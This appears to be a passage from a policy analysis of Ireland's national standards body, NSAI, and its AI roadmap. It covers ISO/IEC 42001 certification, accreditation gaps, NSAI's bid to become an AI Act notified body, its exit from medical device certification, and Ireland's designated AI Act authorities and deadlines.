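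The secrecy also makes Irish influence hard to interpret. The online platform JTC 21 uses shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. If NSAI appoints an engineer from an American company's Dublin office, the platform lists that person only as an Irish appointee. NSAI presented Ireland's many large technology companies as an advantage in standards work, and they may be one, but more Irish influence could also mean more influence for those companies.

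### Progress on actions 5 and 6

For action 5, there is good evidence that Irish experts took part but little evidence of what they changed. The Dublin plenary was a clear achievement. The posts in SC 42 were more impressive, but Ireland already held them when NSAI published the roadmap, so they are not a result of it. NSAI could show progress more clearly without breaking confidentiality, for example by reporting each year how many Irish experts sit in each working group and which posts they hold.

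Action 6 has progressed a little. The small firms that joined the Irish delegation in November 2024 were the sort of newcomers NSAI had promised to recruit. Researchers and other specialists who need money to take part can also apply to StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts. But the action was about the membership of SC 18, and a varied delegation at one meeting doesn't show that the committee is diverse. NSAI's web page on the committee doesn't list the members. Since members register through NSAI, it could publish how many work for multinationals, small firms, universities, public bodies and charities.

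## Certification, the notified body plan and Ireland's AI Act authorities

NSAI now sells an AI certificate based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a member of its AI committee edited. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. An annex contains 38 controls on matters such as data quality, logging and information for users. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and explains why it leaves out any others.

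### What the auditor checks

NSAI audits in two stages. In the first, its auditors read the documents, check what the system covers and whether management is committed to it, and tell the client about any gaps. In the second, they check whether the system works in practice. NSAI then usually audits a certified organisation every year and fully reassesses it every three years. An audit's length depends mainly on how many people work on AI, with adjustments for regulated sectors, high-risk uses and reliance on suppliers.

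Suppose an Irish software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. An auditor would want evidence that the firm had assessed the tool's effects on applicants, planned tests for bias, run them and acted on the results. The auditor would not normally repeat the tests. The standard also does not limit how much worse the tool may perform for one group than for another, so the firm sets its own limit.

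The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the firm manages AI in an organised way, but weak evidence that this particular tool is fair. The firm also chooses which activities to put forward for certification, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the tool.

The auditor may also see less than customers expect. NSAI's *Request For Quotation Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* form allows a client to declare in advance that it will not share items such as source code, raw datasets or security logs. The client can have good reasons for this, such as protecting the privacy of people in the data, but it limits what the auditor can verify.

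### Why the certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act

In its 2023 roadmap, NSAI stated that ISO/IEC 42001 was intended to "provide the basis for conformity assessment procedures". The standard has not done so under the AI Act, because the Commission found it unsuitable and has not cited it in the Official Journal. NSAI's sales page for the standard includes a general warning about citation.

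One obstacle was that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define "risk" differently. In ISO/IEC 42001 it means the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so a failed product launch counts. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI's effects on people, but leaves it a lot of freedom to decide which effects are acceptable.

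EN 18286, the European quality management standard cited in October 2026, follows the Act more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It is for providers of high-risk systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is also for organisations that only use AI. The Act's article on quality management requires a provider to have, among other things, a strategy for complying with the law, testing procedures, and arrangements for monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. A provider that meets EN 18286 is presumed to satisfy this article. It must show separately that its system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight.

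NSAI's sales page doesn't distinguish clearly enough between ISO/IEC 42001 certification and compliance with the AI Act. It describes certification as "a ready-made framework to demonstrate compliance" with new regulations. Much of the work for ISO/IEC 42001 would be useful preparation for the AI Act, but certification alone would not demonstrate compliance with it.

### A new service without confirmed accreditation

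NSAI has not published a start date for the service. The service probably began in 2026, since a draft of NSAI's quotation form refers to the Irish edition of the standard, which came out in April that year.

There is no evidence that the service is accredited. In INAB's schedule of 17 February 2026, NSAI's accreditation for certifying management systems covers seven schemes (quality, environment, energy, information security, workplace safety and two for food safety), but none for AI. NSAI may have launched the service and sought accreditation after that date, but its page on the certificate does not mention accreditation.

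A certifier may legally work without accreditation for a voluntary scheme, but then no outside body has confirmed that its auditors are competent to judge AI management. Accreditation for this work is available, and Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, has granted it to BSI.

On 11 July 2023, in the same month that NSAI published the roadmap, INAB suspended part of NSAI's accreditation for management systems after an audit found failures to meet the rules, according to the Oireachtas. NSAI could continue ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 audits on certain conditions. INAB renewed the accreditation that August, but the problem had arisen in a field NSAI had worked in for many years.

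The new service arguably meets the loosely worded performance indicator for action 3, even without accreditation. The other half of action 3, preparing to become a notified body, has gone much less well.

### The argument for an AI notified body

NSAI argued that assessing high-risk AI "aligns well with NSAI's existing functions", because it was already a notified body for medical devices, measuring instruments and construction products and had long sold certification. It also pointed out that its medical device assessors would have to deal with AI components in any case. On that basis it began preparing to seek designation.

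Some of NSAI's auditing experience would carry over. An organisation that can audit a factory impartially already has procedures for handling conflicts of interest, complaints and confidential documents. But assessing a face recognition system also requires people who can evaluate training data and test a model, and NSAI did not explain in the roadmap where it would find them.

NSAI also overstated the demand. In the foreword, Larkin wrote that conformity of high-risk AI would be shown "through the conformity assessment work of notified bodies". That is true of only some systems, because the procedures in Article 43 of the AI Act lead to very different results for different products.

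A CV-screening tool that ranks applicants is high-risk under the Act, which lists hiring as a high-risk use. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as this tool does. The provider must therefore complete a conformity assessment, which it does itself, without a notified body. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

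Some biometric identification systems compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a watchlist. The provider of such a system can choose between checking the system itself and using a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements. If those standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" as a substitute for missing standards. Only the quality management standard had been cited by late 2026, so a provider would need a notified body if the rules applied today.

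This assessor would be a notified body designated under the AI Act itself, the role NSAI wanted. Its inspection would go much deeper than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. It would review the quality management system and technical documentation, with full access to the training and testing data, and could run its own tests. If other means of checking failed, it could also demand access to the model.

Systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities are an exception. A market surveillance authority does the notified body's job for these, and in Ireland that is the Data Protection Commission. So NSAI could not have assessed a face recognition system built for the Irish police, a likely customer for such technology.

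If a hospital scanner contains AI software that flags possible strokes, medical device law requires a notified body to assess the software. This requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer follows the medical device procedure, and the same notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements, so a separate AI notified body is unnecessary. The medical notified body must, however, show that it has enough expertise in AI. Simple devices that need no notified body under medical device law do not become high-risk by this route.

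Of the three fields in which NSAI cited its experience as a notified body, medical devices was its best argument because only that field led directly to work under the AI Act. The Act applies its high-risk rules to AI in listed product categories, which include medical devices, toys and lifts but not measuring instruments or construction products.

### The withdrawal from medical devices

NSAI is now leaving that field. On 30 July 2026 its board decided to begin an orderly exit from certifying medical products. The enterprise department gave five reasons in a statement to The Irish Times, as reported by Chen (2026), in *NSAI NB 0050 Medical Devices Divestment 2026*, a guide for manufacturers:

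- the financial viability of the service
- recruiting and keeping staff
- maintaining its designation by the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA), which oversees notified bodies for medical devices
- productivity
- competition from other certifiers

An earlier sign of trouble came when NSAI stopped certifying in-vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, for about three months, apparently from December 2024 to March 2025. The HPRA had designated NSAI to certify them only in February 2023, according to the Oireachtas (2024). The Currency's *Some medical device checks suspended at NSAI* described the suspension as NSAI's own decision, but its later article, *Suspension of in vitro medical device checks lifted at national standards body*, attributed it to the HPRA.

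A staff dispute that began over one proposed redundancy was already under way when the board decided to withdraw. In *National Standards Authority* (2026), the trade union Unite announced that product reviewers would stop billable conformity assessment work from 4 August, and accused NSAI of seeking permission for compulsory redundancies. On 8 August, The Irish Times' *National Standards Authority of Ireland plans up to 20 redundancies* (2026) confirmed the withdrawal and the plans for up to 20 redundancies.

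NSAI hopes to transfer the unit to an established testing and certification company. NSAI's director of medical devices, Claire Dyson, told clients that "very little changes" in the short term, but Chen found no named buyer by 24 August. TEAM-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, still listed NSAI as a member in its *TEAM NB Member List* (2026), published that month.

NSAI has given no public end date for the service either. EU law requires a notified body that plans to stop work to give manufacturers and its supervising authority a year's notice. If NSAI closed the service in the ordinary way instead of selling it, the service would therefore run until at least the end of July 2027. Certificates could then remain valid for another nine months if a different notified body agreed in writing to take responsibility for the devices.

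Irish manufacturers can use a notified body anywhere in the EU, so the exit does not prevent them from selling AI-based devices, but it makes assessment less convenient. The Currency reported that the industry would be left without a local certifier, although a buyer could keep the unit in Ireland.

The damage to the AI plan is greater. NSAI is losing its only established route into AI Act assessments, as well as staff used to examining complex products that contain software. At least three of the department's reasons would also apply to an AI notified body: AI specialists are hard to recruit on a public body's pay, large European certifiers would compete for the same clients, and the market left to NSAI would consist mostly of biometric systems sold to private customers. If NSAI couldn't make medical device assessment pay in a country with a large medical device industry, it is hard to see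 how it would cover the cost of a specialist AI team.

### Has NSAI been designated?

NSAI is almost certainly not yet a notified body under the AI Act. No application or designation has come to light. A designation would end with an entry in NANDO, the European Commission's public database, according to INAB's *Overview of notified bodies*.

A background note to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke appoints Michael McCarthy as Chairperson to the Board* (June 2026) also suggests that NSAI had no AI designation. It lists standards, measurement and certification among NSAI's services and mentions AI only in a reference to the Top Team. The note was not meant as a full list of NSAI's legal roles, but an AI designation would have been an obvious thing to include.

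### The authorities Ireland chose

Ireland decided to spread enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators. The government named eight authorities on 5 March 2025, according to Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight*. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, gave the first designations legal force on 25 July through S.I. 366, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025). By 16 September there were fifteen authorities (Department of Enterprise, 2025).

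NSAI is not among the fifteen authorities listed in the Department of Enterprise's *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*. They include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Workplace Relations Commission, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, and several transport and safety bodies. NSAI regulates shop scales through its Legal Metrology Service but has no equivalent role for AI.

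Four of the fifteen are also notifying authorities, each for certain products under S.I. 366.

| Notifying authority | Products that may contain high-risk AI |
|---|---|
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Machinery, toys, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, personal protective equipment, gas appliances |
| Minister for Transport | Recreational craft, cableways |
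| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices, in-vitro diagnostics |
| Commission for Communications Regulation | Radio equipment |

This arrangement keeps NSAI out of the notifying role, which removes one legal obstacle to NSAI becoming a notified body. Another remains, because S.I. 366 names no notifying authority for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The gap matters only for biometrics, but that is where a new AI notified body would find work. An Irish organisation that wanted to assess face recognition systems would have had no Irish authority to apply to.

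Later legislation does not appear to have closed this gap. The Department of Enterprise's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes the minister's amendment to the regulations only as adding market surveillance authorities. None of the 139 section headings in the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) refers to notified bodies or notifying authorities.

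That Act became law on 21 July 2026, and almost all of it came into operation ten days later, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026). It provides for the AI Office of Ireland, formally Oifig IS na hÉireann, which is to coordinate the regulators, give them access to technical expertise and promote AI innovation and literacy. The Act also covers a regulatory sandbox, real-world tests of high-risk systems, inspectors' powers, and fines.

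The AI Office does not replace the sectoral regulators or certify AI systems. The Act gives NSAI no formal role and does not amend the law that established it. NSAI can still contribute outside expertise as the national standards body, for example by explaining new standards to regulators.

### Action 7 and the new dates

In action 7, NSAI had called for early designation so that regulators could prepare and assessors could apply as soon as possible. Ireland made its first designations only eight days before the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025. The ban on certain AI practices had applied since February, and the civil liberties group ICCL had pressed for faster action in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*.

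The first designations covered AI in products, financial services and some sensitive public uses such as policing, but left hiring and several other high-risk uses without a market surveillance authority. The September announcement expanded the list, and the minister was still adding authorities in 2026.

Action 7 also called for procedures for designating AI notified bodies. Ireland has named authorities to designate these bodies for AI in products, but no published Irish procedure specific to the AI Act has been found. The action is therefore mostly complete for regulators but much less complete for notified bodies, a group NSAI hoped to join.

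EU lawmakers have since given everyone more time. Hayes Solicitors' *The European Parliament and Council Reach Agreement on the AI Digital Omnibus* traces the amendments from a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 to Parliament's final approval on 16 June. The main dates for high-risk systems are now:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
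| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies need to be careful with older guidance, including the Department of Enterprise's explainer, which gives the original dates.

The delay also affects how to judge action 3, which was due before the AI Act applied. NSAI still has a year to obtain a designation before the new date for biometric systems. That is probably enough for a well-prepared applicant with a team in place and an authority to apply to, but there is no public evidence that NSAI has either.
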